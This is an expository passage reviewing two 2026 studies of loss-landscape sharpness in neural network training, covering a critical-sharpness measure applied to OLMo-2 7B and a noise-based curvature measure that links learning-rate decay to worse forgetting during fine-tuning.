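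In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) define the critical sharpness as 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which the optimizer's next update would raise the loss. To find that rate, they double or halve a trial rate until they have bracketed it and then narrow the bracket, which usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

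On a quadratic loss, critical sharpness under gradient descent is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the gradient lies along each eigenvector. Critical sharpness therefore cannot exceed the sharpness, and is close to it only when the gradient points in the sharpest direction. In a fully connected network trained with full batches, the sharpness climbed gradually, while the critical sharpness stayed nearly constant and then jumped to the threshold, much as directional smoothness does. With smaller batches, both quantities rose from the start.

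For adaptive optimizers, the corresponding quantity is the preconditioned sharpness. Kalra and colleagues compared it with the critical sharpness on a GPT-style Transformer that they trained on web text with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. The preconditioned sharpness fell as they raised the learning rate, stayed at its threshold while they held the rate constant, and rose when they then lowered it. The critical sharpness changed in the same way at a somewhat lower level.

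They then measured the critical sharpness of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters and published training checkpoints. Pretraining covered 4 trillion tokens (word fragments), and a later stage covered 50 billion. The critical sharpness fell rapidly early on, then rose through the rest of pretraining and the later stage. The learning rate was falling almost all this time, so the threshold was rising too.

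This is the first evidence of progressive sharpening at that scale, but it is indirect. The critical sharpness can rise because the Hessian grows, because the optimizer's scaling changes, or because the updates turn toward sharper directions. The comparison on the smaller Transformer makes the third cause less of a concern but does not distinguish between the first two.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) use a measure that does not involve the optimizer. They add random noise to all the weights and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without noise. For small noise, this is about half the noise variance times the sum of the eigenvalues of the Gauss–Newton term, so it tracks total curvature rather than the largest eigenvalue. They checked it against true sharpness on a model with 14 million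 parameters.

By this measure, the sharpness of five language models rose during pretraining. Two of them, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, had a long phase with a constant learning rate. Their measured sharpness was flat during that phase and rose steeply once the learning rate began to fall. Cohen and colleagues had seen the same response when they cut the learning rate partway through training a small network.

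More than one limit on curvature could produce this pattern. Lowering η raises the 2/η threshold, but it also reduces the effect of noise. Agarwala and Pennington's limit on the sum of the NTK eigenvalues is proportional to B/η, so it rises too, and Rofin and colleagues' measure depends on a closely related sum. In either case, some mechanism raises the curvature as soon as the limit allows, and neither study of language models identifies that mechanism.

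The added curvature seems to make a model harder to fine-tune, or train further on a narrower task. Earlier work had found that longer pretraining can make a model lose more of its general abilities during fine-tuning, a problem called catastrophic overtraining. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in pretraining for the same number of steps. With high fine-tuning learning rates, later checkpoints lost more accuracy on general tasks. For SmolLM3, the drop in accuracy suddenly grew when the pretraining learning rate began to fall.

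They trace this to how a single step affects the model. The angle between the model's internal representations before and after fine-tuning grew roughly in proportion to step length, but the reduction in fine-tuning loss grew more slowly because the loss curves upward along the step. Longer steps therefore change the representations more for the same reduction in loss. Sharper checkpoints had the same effect as longer steps, which fits the idea that step length matters relative to the curvature.

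In four one-billion-parameter models, lower fine-tuning learning rates preserved more general ability at the same fine-tuning loss. Rofin and colleagues describe the link between learning rate decay and sharpness as correlational. But in the stretch before the decay, SmolLM3's curvature stayed flat while the model trained on new text, so extra text alone is unlikely to have caused the later rise.
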